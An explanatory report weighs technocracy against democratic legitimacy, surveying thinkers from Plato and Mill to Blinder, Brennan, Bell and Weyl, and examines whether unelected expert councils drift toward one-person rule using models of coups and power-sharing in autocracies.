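# Democratic legitimacy versus technocracy: does government by experts lead to strongman rule?

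## What the dispute is about

Technocracy is government by people who hold power because of their expertise. The idea is as old as Plato, who wanted philosophers to rule, and its defenders still think trained people would govern better than elected politicians. Critics often raise two objections. The first is that experts who never face an election tend to end up under a strongman. The second is that elections exist to settle disagreements among people who want different things, so better policy could not make up for losing elections.

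In 1997 the economist Alan Blinder asked, in *Is Government Too Political?*, why the United States leaves taxes to Congress but interest rates to the Federal Reserve, its central bank. He had recently served on the president's Council of Economic Advisers and then as the Fed's vice chairman. The usual defence of an independent central bank is that monetary policy needs technical judgement, and that politicians facing an election are tempted to put off fighting inflation because it raises unemployment for a while, well before the benefit arrives. Blinder pointed out that tax reform is technical too, and that the pain also comes before the benefit.

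Blinder sketched an independent tax authority with a professional staff. The president would appoint its members for fixed terms, and they could be removed only for cause. Congress would set the goals by deciding whether to tax income or consumption, whether to favour saving or home ownership, and how much to redistribute. The authority would then either settle some of the details itself or design a whole package for Congress to accept or reject in a single vote. Blinder stopped short of advocating this, but he thought it would "almost certainly" produce a fairer and more efficient tax code than the existing one.

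An opponent can grant nearly all of that and still object. Suppose every economist agreed that a lower tax on capital gains would raise investment but also favour the wealthy. Whether to cut the tax would then depend on how much one minds favouring the wealthy, and economists can't settle that with economics. Blinder agrees, and leaves that choice to legislators. He also admits to a dilemma that he doesn't really solve. Lobbies do the most harm on questions that create gains and losses for particular groups, which is a reason to take those questions away from politicians. But there is also a reason to leave them with politicians, since they call for the most judgement about who should win and who should lose.

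Another opponent might ask what happens if the tax authority turns out badly. In Blinder's design, Congress could take back the power it had delegated. A council of economists with no parliament above it would lack that check.

### The terms, and some test cases

Technocracy has a strong form, in which the experts answer to no electorate, and a weak form, in which elected bodies delegate limited tasks to them.

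An independent central bank is weak technocracy. The Fed's governors do not take orders from the president on interest rates. But Congress created the Fed, gave it two goals (maximum employment and stable prices) and can overturn its decisions by passing a law. The president nominates the governors and the Senate confirms them. Blinder compares Congress to Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast because he knew he would be tempted later. Brookings (2016) lists some less noble motives for independence, including stopping the other party from pumping up the economy when it takes power and giving politicians somebody to blame. Weak technocracy also applies to fewer areas of policy than people tend to assume. Blinder (2024) calls it a myth that economists have enormous influence on American policy, and says that outside monetary policy they don't.

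Some European countries have had technocrat-led cabinets, which are closer to the border. Commentators have called them a "suspension of democracy". In *Technocratic Governments in Europe*, Pastorella (2015) set out to test that charge by comparing them with party governments. Under this report's definitions, they count as weak technocracy as long as an elected parliament can vote them out.

Expert training alone does not make a ruler a technocrat. A February 1933 article on the American craze for *Technocracy* quoted Al Smith, a former governor of New York, who joked that the country had just finished "an era of government by engineers in Washington" and hadn't seemed to like it. He meant Herbert Hoover, a mining engineer. But voters elected Hoover in 1928 and voted him out in 1932.

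A one-party state run by engineers is harder to classify. No electorate can remove its leaders, so it can't be the weak form. It is the strong form if the party promotes people for technical skill, but ordinary party rule if they rose through loyalty and happen to have engineering degrees. In real cases, such as China before Xi Jinping, both skill and loyalty matter for promotion.

*Electoral accountability* is the power of voters to use regular, contested elections to remove those who govern. A referendum that a ruler calls whenever he expects to win does not count, and neither does a ballot with one name on it. A one-party state therefore has no electoral accountability. Central bankers are accountable to voters indirectly, through the politicians who appoint them and can rewrite their instructions. An elected president who ignores the courts is still accountable in this sense, provided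 that he must face a fair vote at the end of his term. A fair vote becomes less certain if the courts he ignores are the ones that enforce election law.

*Democratic legitimacy* is a right to rule that comes from the governed having an equal say. The engineers' one-party state could be popular and still lack it. The central bank gets its legitimacy from the legislature that set it up. The president who ignores the courts is a disputed case, since he will point to the votes he won and his critics will reply that courts protect the rules that make those votes count equally. *Epistocracy* is a system that gives more political power to those who know more, for instance through weighted votes. It can hold regular, contested elections and remove bad governments, but it lacks democratic legitimacy because people don't have an equal say.

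*Personal rule*, or strongman rule, is rule by one leader whom no party, army, court or council can constrain or remove. Political scientists also call it personalist rule. Many unelected governments don't fit this definition. An *institutionalised autocracy* is an unelected government in which a party, army or council still constrains the leader. A one-party state is an example if its central committee can remove the leader in practice. *Collective leadership* is rule by a small group whose members share power and can check one another. Even a strongman needs the support of some people, such as generals, police chiefs and party bosses, to stay in power, and those people are his *ruling coalition*.

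*Personalisation* is the process by which a leader takes power from the group he governs with. It is a matter of degree and can reverse. An elected president who ignores the courts has escaped one constraint, but he is not yet a personal ruler if his party can block him or voters can remove him. He isn't a technocrat either, so "unelected" and "strongman" are not synonyms.

### From public servants to a Continental Director

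The word "technocracy" appeared occasionally before the First World War, but its modern sense comes from William Henry Smyth, an engineer in Berkeley, California. In *Technocracy* (1919), he wrote that he had "coined the term" for what the United States had become during the war, when the government organised the country's scientists, technicians and industry around a single purpose. He wanted to keep this arrangement in peacetime.

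Smyth thought of this as a kind of democracy. He called it "rationalized Industrial Democracy", and its scientists and technicians were to be "honored Public Servants". He had a low opinion of majority rule, but he preferred it to any government based on self-interest, and he left the nation's ultimate purpose to general agreement. Yet he wanted a National Council of Scientists "supreme over all other National Institutions", whose members would rise through "realized capability and recognized social worth". His sketch of the council includes no elections and no procedure for dismissing a council that served the public badly. He was reassured by his belief that people driven by the desire to know have no wish to master other people. His case depends largely on this being true of scientists once they hold power, and he offered little evidence for it.

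Howard Scott made "technocracy" the name of a movement. Since 1919 he had belonged to a small circle of engineers and economists who studied industry. In 1932, at the bottom of the Depression, he became briefly famous for claiming that the price system was about to collapse. The Technocrats' Magazine (1933) printed his assurance that technocracy meant "government by science" and had "no connotation of dictatorship by the technician".

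The official textbook of Scott's organisation, Technocracy, Inc., which the 2010 On Line Technocracy Study Course project has put on the web, includes a detailed plan for governing all of North America. Each major industry and public service, about 90 of them in an early version, would have a director. Superiors would appoint people to posts, as the Bell Telephone system did with its engineers. The directors, about 100 people, would form a council called the Continental Control and choose one of their own members as Continental Director, who would serve until retirement. The council could veto his decisions by a two-thirds vote or, if someone brought charges, recall him by the same margin, but the public could do neither. The textbook considers equality and democracy and finds them "unable to contribute any factors of design".

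This plan is strong technocracy. On paper it is also an institutionalised autocracy, because a council constrains the leader, but the constraint looks weak. If the council has 100 members, a recall takes 67 votes, so 34 loyal colleagues could keep a Director in office. His immediate staff includes the head of the armed forces, who would also control the police. However, the council as a whole fills vacancies among the industrial directors, which would make it harder for him to pack the council with friends.

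Scott's own organisation did not get even that far. In *Technocracy* (1944), the first half of a hostile account for a Marxist journal, Paul Temple described how a group that had compiled statistics on industry became an outfit with uniforms, salutes, fleets of grey cars and a Leader. In the second half, *A Totalitarian Fantasy* (1944), he reported that the by-laws set out the duties of numerous officials but not how to choose the director-in-chief or what his powers were. When someone asked Scott how he had become chief, he replied, "I got here first." Temple despised Scott and thought him a fascist, which colours his account, but he took the reply from a report in *The Nation*. The episode is a clear case of people who thought hard about competence but gave almost no thought to the person in charge. It is weak evidence about what expert governments turn into, because Scott ran a club with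 no army, and its members could leave.

The technocracy movement faded quickly after 1933. In *Technocracy and the American dream* (1977), the historian William Akin argues that this happened because the movement never worked out a political philosophy that could reconcile its "technological aristocracy" with democracy.

### Three questions that people run together

The dispute involves three questions: who would decide best, who has the right to decide, and how people can remove a ruler who turns out badly. Arguments about technocracy often go wrong because someone answers one question and assumes that this settles the others.

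The *Technocracy Study Course* uses the telephone system as an example, observing that nobody elects telephone engineers and the telephones work. A circuit that breaks Ohm's law (the rule relating current, voltage and resistance) will fail even if the chief engineer orders it, and an experiment can show which of two competing designs is better. This is a strong case for letting experts decide when everyone agrees on the goal, as they do with telephones. But the *Course* also notes that the standard changed at the top of the company. Engineers judged the system by whether calls went through, while the financial side judged it by the dividends it paid. No experiment on circuits can settle which standard should take priority. When a parliament argues over taxes, its members are often disagreeing about what the taxes should achieve as well as how to achieve it.

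The right to decide is a separate matter because a body can be good at something without being entitled to do it. Blinder's tax authority might write a better tax code than Congress would, but it would still need Congress to give it the job. According to *Extrinsic Democratic Proceduralism* (Destri, 2020), instrumentalist philosophers think democracy gets its value from its outcomes, while proceduralists think democratic decision-making is valuable in itself. For a strict instrumentalist, evidence that experts decide better would strongly support letting them rule, but a proceduralist could accept that evidence and still deny that experts should rule.

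Removal matters even to someone who is satisfied on both other counts, because able rulers get old or change their minds about whom they serve. Blinder's rule for expert bodies is that "Delegated authority must be retrievable", and in his scheme elected politicians retrieve it. A strong technocracy has no such politicians, so removing the leader is left to the leader's colleagues, who may be too afraid to try.

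### The two arguments

The *drift argument* is the claim that expert government without elections tends towards personal rule. If voters cannot remove a leader, only the people around him can, and he has strong reasons to take that power away from them.

The *disagreement argument* is the claim that elections exist to settle conflicts among people with different preferences, not to find the policy that maximises welfare. On this view, experts cannot determine whose preferences should give way, so nobody can judge a government by welfare alone.

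People who make the disagreement argument usually object to the idea that society has one general interest and that the only problem is to identify it. Caramani (2017), in *Will vs. Reason*, finds this idea in both technocracy and populism. Technocrats expect experts to work out the general interest by reasoning, and populists expect a leader to voice it as the will of the people. The alternative is party democracy, which City Journal's *We're Not So Different, You and I* describes as "regulated rivalry". In a party democracy, competing interests and values are all in principle equally legitimate and take turns winning.

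The drift argument is about consequences, so someone who cares only about welfare can accept it, and historical evidence could refute it. A handful of expert councils that governed for generations without producing a strongman would seriously weaken it. Those councils would not weaken the disagreement argument, which is about what government is for, because the people who lost out under their decisions would still have had no say in them. The disagreement argument would lose most of its force if nearly everybody wanted the same things, or if good results were enough to give a government the right to rule. Neither discovery would weaken the drift argument, since people who agree about everything still need a way to remove a leader who has stopped caring what they want.

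The two arguments also differ in scope. The drift argument is an objection to strong technocracy, and it gives little reason to object to a tax authority that Congress could abolish with an ordinary vote. The disagreement argument also applies to that authority wherever a supposedly technical detail of the tax code decides who pays.

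## The case for government by experts

Most people already rely on experts to treat illness and design bridges, and advocates of giving experts more power would extend that reliance to government. They argue that some policies are better than others by standards nearly everyone shares, since hardly anyone prefers a famine to a harvest or a depression to a mild recession. People who have studied a subject are better at predicting what a policy will do. Most voters haven't studied tariffs, for example, and have little reason to, because one vote almost never decides a national election. Advocates conclude that political power should depend more on knowledge than it does now.

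Opponents dispute how far the shared standard applies, but even someone who accepts it can reject the conclusion. The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some political questions have correct answers and that some people know more of them, but he denies that this gives anyone a right to rule. In *Return of the Philosopher King?*, an excerpt from a draft of his book *Against Democracy* (2016), Jason Brennan puts Estlund's objection this way: "You may know better, but who made you boss?" Brennan, a philosopher at Georgetown University who wants to limit the vote, agrees with Estlund on this point. His sister-in-law, a dietitian, knows better than he does what he should eat, but she may not force him to eat it. Anyone who argues for government by experts therefore needs a further reason why experts' knowledge should give them power.

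### Plato's ship and Mill's extra votes

In *The Republic*, Plato compares the state to a ship whose captain is bigger and stronger than the crew but somewhat deaf, short-sighted and knows little about navigation. The sailors fight over the helm, though none of them has learned to navigate, and they are ready to cut to pieces anyone who says that it can be taught. They drug the captain, raid the stores, and praise whoever helped them take over as a skilled pilot. They would dismiss a man who had studied the stars and winds as a useless star-gazer.

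Plato's Socrates explains that the mutinous sailors stand for the politicians of his day. He complains mainly that the skills needed to win power have little to do with those needed to use it well. Blinder (2020), in *The Lamppost Theory of Economic Policy*, makes the milder complaint that politicians use economics as a drunk uses a lamppost, "for support, not for illumination".

Plato justifies giving power to philosophers partly by their character. Someone who truly loves the truth will have little appetite for money or pleasure, so the city can safely trust him. But Plato thought such people were rare, and that the most gifted turn out worst when they are badly educated. Brennan sides with Aristotle, who replied that no philosopher kings are available. Brennan adds that an office with a philosopher king's powers would attract people who wanted to abuse it, which concedes much of the argument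 that government by experts drifts toward strongman rule.

John Stuart Mill wanted to keep elections and give educated people more votes. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he argued that when two people with a joint interest disagree about what to do, one has to give way, and it should be the one with the worse judgement. He also thought that everyone affected should have a voice, because shutting people out altogether treats them as if they count for nothing. In his view, giving someone else a louder voice was no insult if anybody could understand the grounds for it.

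Mill would have preferred to test education directly, but Britain had no general system of examinations, so he used occupation instead. A foreman would get more votes than a labourer, and a banker or manufacturer more than a tradesman, if they had done the job for perhaps three years. Graduates and members of the professions would also qualify. He rejected property as a test because wealth depended too much on luck, and he insisted that even the poorest person could claim extra votes by passing a voluntary examination.

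Mill set one absolute limit, that the educated must never have enough votes to outweigh everyone else. He expected manual labourers to pass laws in their own interest if they had a majority, and the educated to do the same. He wrote that people whom nobody can resist are usually too pleased with their own opinions to listen. The limit matters because his occupational test would have given employers extra votes in every dispute over wages.

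### Brennan's incompetent juries

To argue that political power should depend on knowledge, Brennan (2011) asks in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* what incompetent people are entitled to do to others. He imagines a jury that ignores the trial and convicts anyway, another that convicts because of a conspiracy theory, and a third that convicts because the defendant is a Muslim. He thinks the defendant would have no duty to accept any of these verdicts, even if one happened to be correct and even if most juries do better.

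Brennan draws from these cases what he calls the competence principle, which holds that it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property, or to seriously change their prospects, through a decision made incompetently or in a morally unreasonable way. Governments do all of these things to people who can't opt out, and voters choose who governs. He concludes that an ignorant electorate wrongs the people it governs just as an ignorant jury wrongs a defendant.

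*Return of the Philosopher King?* lists five kinds of epistocracy that might put this right:

- Only citizens who show that they are competent may vote.
- Everyone votes, but more competent citizens get additional votes, as Mill proposed.
- A lottery picks thousands of citizens, who may vote once they have completed some training.
- Elected legislators make the laws, and an expert body can veto them.
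- Everyone votes and takes a quiz on basic political facts, and the quiz scores determine how much each vote counts, perhaps after a statistical correction for race, income and sex.

Nobody has tried the most promising of these systems, so Brennan argues only that some feasible version would probably outperform democracy, and that people should adopt it if it does. He admits that restricting the vote is somewhat unjust, because reasonable people could object to how it distributes power, but he thinks universal suffrage is more unjust.

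This argument relies heavily on comparing the electorate to a jury, a comparison that fits some elections better than others. A jury has to decide what happened, but an electorate also chooses what the country should aim for, and a quiz on political facts doesn't measure who is good at choosing those aims.

### Promotion by merit in China

Daniel Bell, a political theorist who taught for years at Tsinghua University in Beijing, defends a system with no elections at the top. In ChinaFile's *Is There a China Model?*, he summarizes it as "Democracy on the bottom, experimentation in the middle, and meritocracy on top". He argues that villagers can choose well because they know the candidates and understand the issues. At higher levels of government, the problems are harder and mistakes do more harm, so he thinks officials should rise through examinations and then through their record in lower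 posts.

Bell (2017), in *Assessing China's Political System*, argues that national elections would wreck government by experts. A political novice could win, as Donald Trump did, and make a beginner's mistakes. Leaders would spend their time raising money and repeating the same speech. They would also favour voters over foreigners and future generations, who have no vote but are affected by what a large country does.

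Bell argues that government by experts is legitimate in China because the public accepts it. He cites surveys in which more people support government by able guardians than support choosing leaders by election. The idea also has a 2,500-year history in China, and he doesn't recommend it for Italy or Canada. But it is hard to know how much the surveys show. In *Author's Response*, Bell (2026) reports with regret that nobody could publish his debate with his critics in mainland China, so respondents have had little chance to hear the other side.

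Bell also regrets that, as dean of a faculty at Shandong University in 2022, he had to help enforce coronavirus lockdowns that, by his account, were clearly going to fail. He says the whole system has become more centralised and more repressive. One critic, Yao, objects that political meritocracy has no mechanism to stop a charismatic leader from becoming a tyrant. Bell replies that China still has "some form of collective leadership", although he isn't sure how it works. He attributes the repression to other causes, including American pressure and an anti-corruption campaign that made enemies of many officials. He expects a younger generation of leaders to be more open.

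Bell's account of how China's leadership changed is a weak answer to Yao, since Bell doesn't identify anyone who could remove the top leader. In Bell and Zhang (2025), *Which Political System Is Appropriate for China?*, the legal scholar Zhang Qianfan argues that elections are the better way to get good government and prevent abuses of power.

### Blinder, Jones and the central bank

Blinder's tax authority, which would answer to Congress, is a much more modest proposal than Bell's. The economist Garett Jones goes somewhat further than Blinder in *10% Less Democracy* (2020), where he argues that rich democracies would govern themselves better if voters had slightly less influence. He favours longer terms because politicians are braver when the next election is far away. He would also appoint rather than elect people to technical posts such as city treasurer, and give holders of government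 debt some formal say, because they lose money when a government borrows recklessly.

Both men start from the central bank, which most economists regard as a success. It has a narrow job, mainly setting interest rates, and doesn't decide who pays tax or who gets a pension. Anyone can check how it is doing, because statistical offices publish inflation and unemployment figures every month. The legislature can also change the law it works under.

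*Ducking out of the Storm*, a chapter on American monetary policy from the National Bureau of Economic Research, suggests that Congress mostly leaves the Fed alone because the gains and losses from monetary policy don't follow congressional district lines, which gives members little to fight over. Members involve themselves more in bank regulation. If this is right, a tax authority might not be left alone in the same way, since a factory owner who loses a tax break knows which member of Congress to call.

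According to an article in The New York Review of Books, the Fed's mandate to pursue "maximum employment" and "stable prices" is also vague enough to leave the bank considerable leeway. In 2012 the Fed decided for itself that stable prices meant inflation of 2 per cent a year.

*Bank on Democracy*, an essay reposted on a blog in 2020, uses Blinder's reasoning against central banks. It argues that short-term thinking and powerful lobbies also distort policy on Social Security, welfare and much else, so monetary policy needs no special treatment. The best reply is probably that a central bank's results are easier to check than those of foreign policy, for example, which has no published monthly measure of quality.

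Independence can also protect a mistake. *Power seduces*, a post on the economics blog TheMoneyIllusion, gives the example of the Bank of Japan, which became independent in 1997. The post argues that independence kept one government after another from easily fixing the falling prices that followed, though it doesn't blame independence for causing them. Elected politicians did eventually correct the experts, but it took about fifteen years. Shinzo Abe won the election of December 2012 after promising easier money and threatening to rewrite the bank's law, and a month later the bank adopted a 2 per cent inflation target.

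### What each version leaves to voters

| Version | What voters decide | Who can remove the people in charge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plato | Nothing | Only other members of the ruling class |
| Mill | Who sits in parliament, with unequal votes | The whole electorate |
| Brennan | Who governs, though some versions exclude citizens or add an expert veto | Citizens who qualify to vote |
| Bell | Local offices | Colleagues at the top, if anyone |
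| Blinder and Jones | Who governs, and through them the goals of policy | The electorate, and for the experts, the legislature |

The argument that government by experts drifts into strongman rule is aimed at Plato and Bell, whose proposals give voters no way to remove the top leaders. It has little force against Mill, Blinder or Jones.

Brennan keeps regular, contested elections, but somebody has to write the test of competence, and a government that controls the test can choose who gets to vote it out. Officials in the American South used literacy tests for decades to keep Black citizens from voting. Brennan would answer that excluding people for bad reasons doesn't make it wrong to exclude them for good ones, just as a ban on atheist drivers wouldn't discredit driving tests. That is a fair point about justice, but it doesn't explain how to prevent misuse of the test. His lottery looks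 safer because a random draw is harder to rig than an exam, although someone would still have to run the training.

### Can experts predict what people will do?

All of these proposals assume that experts know what their policies will do. The political theorist Jeffrey Friedman doubted this in *Power Without Knowledge* (2019). Moore (2021) sets out Friedman's argument in *Architects and Engineers*. To solve a social problem, a technocrat needs to know whether the problem is real and important, what causes it, what would fix it, what the fix would cost and what side effects it would have. Most of this depends on predicting behaviour, but people act on their own ideas about their situation, and those ideas differ in ways an economist can't easily observe.

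If the government offers a tax break for retirement saving, some people will save more, others will move existing savings into the new account, and some will never hear about it. An economist who assumes that everyone understands the incentive will get the total wrong. Friedman also worries that experts tend not to notice what they are missing, and that a doctorate and a career in public policy can make them more confident without fixing this.

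Economists used the historical relationship between unemployment and inflation, known as the Phillips curve, to steer the economy. Businesses came to expect inflation and adjusted to it, and in the 1970s countries ended up with both high inflation and high unemployment. In *Why I Am Not A Technocrat*, Weyl (2019) counts this as a failure of technocracy, but it was other economists, such as Robert Lucas, who worked out what had gone wrong.

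Defenders of experts have two decent replies to Friedman. First, experts only have to predict better than whoever would decide instead. Ordinary voters also support policies without knowing how people will react, so Friedman's criticism gives no reason to prefer voters to experts. Second, some experts get quick feedback. A central bank that misjudges how people will respond to a rate rise can see its mistake in the figures and correct it, while a government that redesigns its pension system may wait thirty years to learn whether it misjudged them.

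Friedman's alternative was "exitocracy", which would rely less on policies to solve problems and more on people's freedom to leave arrangements that don't suit them. Moore replies that somebody would have to design such a system, which also takes expertise. He compares these designers to architects, whereas Friedman had mostly criticised technocrats who act like engineers and keep adjusting the system.

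### Weyl against Alexander

Glen Weyl is an economist who designs mechanisms, meaning rules such as auctions and voting systems that turn what people want into a decision. He describes himself as an internal critic of technocracy. He mainly argues that every formal model leaves something out, and that the people who build models tend to come from a narrow part of society and overlook the same things. They talk to each other in papers and seminars but take the public's views only as votes, prices or survey answers, so they miss a lot of what outsiders know.

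Many technocrats accept that the public should judge the final results. Weyl objects that people then have to live through a disaster before anyone corrects the plan. This is a problem for Blinder's safeguard, because Congress would probably take power back only after something had gone badly wrong. Weyl wants designers to give up some efficiency for "legibility", meaning that people outside the profession can understand a system well enough to criticise it.

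Weyl's account of privatisation in Eastern Europe in the 1990s fits his argument well. He describes how a small group of advisers from Harvard shaped the process with little public consultation, and how a few oligarchs made fortunes from it. The Ukrainian famine of the early 1930s is a weaker example. Weyl attributes it to Soviet planners who distrusted and punished the people who warned them, but historians disagree about what Stalin intended, and an unaccountable ruler can punish people for their warnings whether or not he relies on a formal model.

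In *Contra Weyl On Technocracy* (2021), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replies to Weyl with cases in which experts overrode the public and were right. One is vaccination in nineteenth-century England, where rallies against it drew tens of thousands of people. Another is the desegregation of American schools, which nine unelected judges ordered despite violent resistance. Alexander also complains that some of the usual examples of technocracy have little to do with expertise. Brasília, Brazil's planned capital, followed its architects' taste, and nobody tested the design first.

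All of Alexander's cases come from countries with elected legislatures, so they are better evidence for delegating to experts than for freeing experts from electoral control. In the English case, Parliament gave way in 1898 and let parents with a conscientious objection refuse the vaccine.

Alexander thinks "technocracy" lumps together several separate choices. A government can plan from above or let things evolve, be more or less democratic, listen to experts or to popular opinion, and consult the people affected or ignore them. It can also decide by fixed rule or by human judgement, the choice that interests him most. He prefers rules in many cases because they are hard to bend. Politicians who draw electoral districts by judgement tend to produce strange shapes that favour their own party, and a short algorithm that tiles the state with compact shapes gives them far less room to cheat.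 He also cites research on diagnosing psychosis, in which an algorithm beat doctors and usually beat doctors who had the algorithm.

In his rejoinder in *Weyl Contra Me On Technocracy*, Weyl concedes that he had not researched the views of Alexander's circle, the online "rationalist" community, very deeply. He denies being against mechanisms, which he has spent his career designing. He also disputes some of the successes Alexander cites. He notes that desegregation came after decades of activism, and he thinks Taiwan handled the coronavirus best. One of the leading figures there was Audrey Tang, a minister who had set out to do things differently from Silicon Valley.

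Alexander and Weyl come to agree that fixed rules can be useful, but still disagree about whether a rule is less biased than a person. Alexander thinks it often is, and that anyone can check. Weyl thinks "mechanism" is a name one group gives to its own way of reasoning so it can claim to be uniquely unbiased and avoid justifying itself to anyone who reasons differently. They also disagree about consultation, which Weyl sees as the way designers find out what they have missed. Alexander points to housing in the San Francisco Bay Area, where neighbours, when asked, usually tell planners to build nothing.

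The research on diagnosis supports Alexander's argument only where people agree on what counts as a right answer and can check it later. Electoral districts are different, because someone has to choose between compact shapes, seats in proportion to votes, and fair representation for minorities before anyone can write the algorithm. Alexander trusts a published rule that the whole country can inspect, while Weyl wants the rule's designers to explain it first in terms accepted by people who don't think in algorithms.

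## The case that unelected expert government becomes one-person rule

Suppose nine specialists govern a country without elections, each running one area such as finance, public health or the electricity grid. They were chosen on merit and have agreed to make the big decisions together. People who make the drift argument expect one of the nine to end up ruling the other eight, even if none of them wanted that at the start.

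### How the chair gets ahead

Specialists often disagree. In an epidemic, the health specialist may want to close the ports while the finance specialist wants to keep them open, and neither can prove the other wrong before the next ship arrives. Nine people can't debate every such question, so they pick a chair to settle disputes between meetings. The chair isn't powerful yet, because the other eight can replace the chair next week.

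The chair soon takes on duller jobs that somebody has to do, such as filling vacancies, setting the agenda and reading the ministries' reports. When the deputy head of the grid retires, the chair appoints a capable engineer who is also an old friend. The others can't easily tell whether the friendship influenced the choice. Baturo and Olar (2026), in *Reshuffles or Dismissals?*, describe autocrats as managers who routinely appoint, promote, demote and move people, sometimes for strategic reasons and sometimes for mundane ones. A chair who is building a following can hide it among ordinary staffing decisions.

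The chair also learns more than his colleagues do. The health and finance specialists each know their own field, but only the chair sees everybody's reports. He can falsely tell each colleague that the others have already agreed, and they may not find out for months.

Control of the police and the army probably matters most. If the chair chooses the officers, colleagues who want to replace him can't be sure those officers would allow it. Howard Scott's Continental Director would have had this control from the start.

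In a democracy, a minister who loses his powers unfairly can go to the courts, to parliament or to the voters, but the nine have no one to appeal to. Boix and Svolik explain in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* that no independent authority can guarantee a deal to share power in a dictatorship, because such an authority would limit the powers that the dictator and his allies want to keep for themselves. The allies can punish a ruler who breaks the deal only by rebelling and replacing him.

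Rebellion is far too drastic a response to one suspicious appointment, so the chair gets away with it. He then has one more friend in a useful post when he makes the next appointment.

### The arithmetic of a rebellion

Boix and Svolik model each ally's choice when a challenger offers the allies a reward for rebelling against the ruler. An ally who stays loyal gets a benefit *b* from the ruler if the rebellion fails and nothing if it succeeds. An ally who rebels gets the challenger's reward, but also suffers a punishment *r* if the rebellion fails. The rebellion succeeds only if more than a share *p* of the allies join it.

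Allies have to plot in secret, so each has a slightly different impression of what the challenger is offering and can't be sure what the others will do. An ally who is exactly undecided has no idea how many will join, and regards every turnout from none to all as equally likely. He therefore thinks the rebellion will fail with probability *p*. Comparing his payoffs, he should rebel only if

reward > *p* × (*b* + *r*).

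In an invented example, half the allies must join a revolt for it to succeed, the ruler gives each ally a benefit worth 1, and each rebel loses 1 if the revolt fails. The allies will then rebel for any reward above 1, so a challenger need only offer slightly more than the ruler already gives them. Now suppose the ruler takes over the secret police and raises the punishment for failure to 3. He also brings in enough of his own people that a revolt needs 80 per cent of the allies. The challenger must now offer more than 3.2. Even if the ruler stopped giving his allies anything, the challenger would have to offer more than 2.4, over twice what was needed before.

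In this way, each gain makes the next one harder to resist. The allies have their best chance to stop the chair when he has done almost nothing wrong, and by the time he has plainly broken the agreement, they may be unable to.

Formal councils help the allies see what the ruler is doing. If the nine meet every Monday, look at the same accounts and require five votes for an appointment, the chair has to break a rule in front of everyone to get his way. Regular meetings also protect an honest chair, because allies who can't see what he is doing may wrongly suspect him of cheating. But Boix and Svolik conclude that councils work only while the threat of rebellion is credible, and that rulers abandon them once power shifts far enough in their favour.

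They tested this with data on when dictatorships keep legislatures. To measure shifts in power between rulers and allies, they used the end of the Cold War and how concentrated a country's exports are in a few products. Both affected the survival of legislatures in the direction they predicted. But these are rather indirect measures of what goes on inside a ruling group, and either could affect legislatures in other ways.

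Rulers sometimes want to keep sharing power with their allies. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) start from the premise that no dictator is automatically secure, so rulers have to share power to keep support beyond their inner circle. The political scientist Beatriz Magaloni argues in *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* that a dictator can benefit from a party that really limits him, because colleagues who trust the arrangement have less reason to plot. They will trust it only if the party controls appointments and they expect the party to last. In the example of the nine, this would mean the council never lets the chair make appointments alone.

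### Contested and established rulers

Svolik (2009), in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, distinguishes two kinds of dictatorship. In a *contested* dictatorship, the leader's allies can credibly threaten to remove him, so he has to keep them reasonably happy. In an *established* dictatorship, which is close to what this report calls personal rule, he has gained so much power at their expense that they can no longer credibly threaten to remove him.

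A leader who shares power has to become sole ruler without provoking a coup. He takes a little power when he thinks nobody will notice or when his colleagues would lose too much by resisting, and each attempt is a risk. In *And Then There Was One!* (2012), Svolik describes how Stalin started as a fairly obscure member of the Soviet leadership, gradually defeated his rivals in it, and brought its main institutions under his personal authority.

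A leader is most at risk of being removed before he is established, so any particular leader may well fail. Suppose he needs five successful grabs for power, and his colleagues have a 20 per cent chance of removing him each time. He has about a one in three chance of completing all five. If they remove him, they need a new chair, who faces the same temptations. If three leaders in a row face these odds, the chance that at least one becomes a personal ruler is about 70 per cent. The odds are invented, and colleagues might write better rules after the first attempt. Still, the drift argument is more plausible as a claim about what happens to a government over several leaders than as a prediction about the first one.

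A failed coup can speed the shift to one-person rule. Data on dictatorships in 114 countries between 1946 and 2010 suggest that leaders who survive a coup attempt by insiders often use it to take power from the rest of the ruling coalition. Failed assassinations and the outbreak of civil wars, which outsiders usually cause, don't seem to have the same effect. One explanation is that a failed coup shows the leader which colleagues to distrust and gives him an excuse to remove them. A coup is the allies' only weapon against him, and a failed attempt may leave them worse off than if they had done nothing.

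When a personal ruler dies, his subordinates may insist on a return to collective leadership so that nobody can threaten all of them again.

### Why colleagues stand by

All eight colleagues would be safer if somebody stopped the chair, but the person who confronts him could lose his job or his life. Each would therefore prefer to leave it to the others, which economists call free riding.

The problem can get worse as the group grows. Game theorists model it simply with the volunteer's dilemma, in which one person's resistance is enough to save everybody. Suppose that being saved is worth 1 to each member and that resisting means losing 0.3. If there are two members and each chooses independently, the equilibrium probability that neither resists is 9 per cent. With ten members, the probability that nobody resists is about 26 per cent. More people could resist, but each is less likely to do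 so because there are nine others to rely on.

A 2026 study looked for free riding between armies and ruling parties in autocracies since 1946, using 2,515 observations, each describing one government in one year. The author counted attempted "reshuffling" coups, in which insiders try to replace the leader while keeping the regime, and separated those led by officers from those led by party officials. The author included failed attempts because the aim was to measure whether elites resisted.

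The army and the party each attempted fewer coups when the other was stronger. In the author's statistical model, an army alongside a very weak party was more likely than not to attempt at least one coup, while an army alongside a strong party had almost no chance of attempting one. The author takes this as evidence that each group leaves the dangerous work to the other.

Coup counts are hard to interpret because an army may leave a leader alone when it is content with him. The study's statistical model allows for two kinds of years without coups, those in which nobody wanted to rebel and those in which people wanted to but didn't. This helps, but the data can't show directly which years were which. A strong party might also keep the leader in check through ordinary votes. The army would then have no need to act, and the low number of coups would count against the drift argument.

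A second test also supported the free-riding explanation. Armies that rely on tanks and other armoured vehicles find it harder to stage a quick, quiet coup, so party officials have less reason to expect help from them. In the study, party-led coup attempts became about 12 per cent more likely with each standard deviation of extra mechanisation, a fairly typical difference between armies.

The author admits that distrust between factions could explain the main pattern just as well. If the army moves against the leader, the party might side with the leader in the hope of a reward. A single powerful group doesn't face this risk. The result on tanks is harder to explain through distrust, but the author still calls the findings preliminary.

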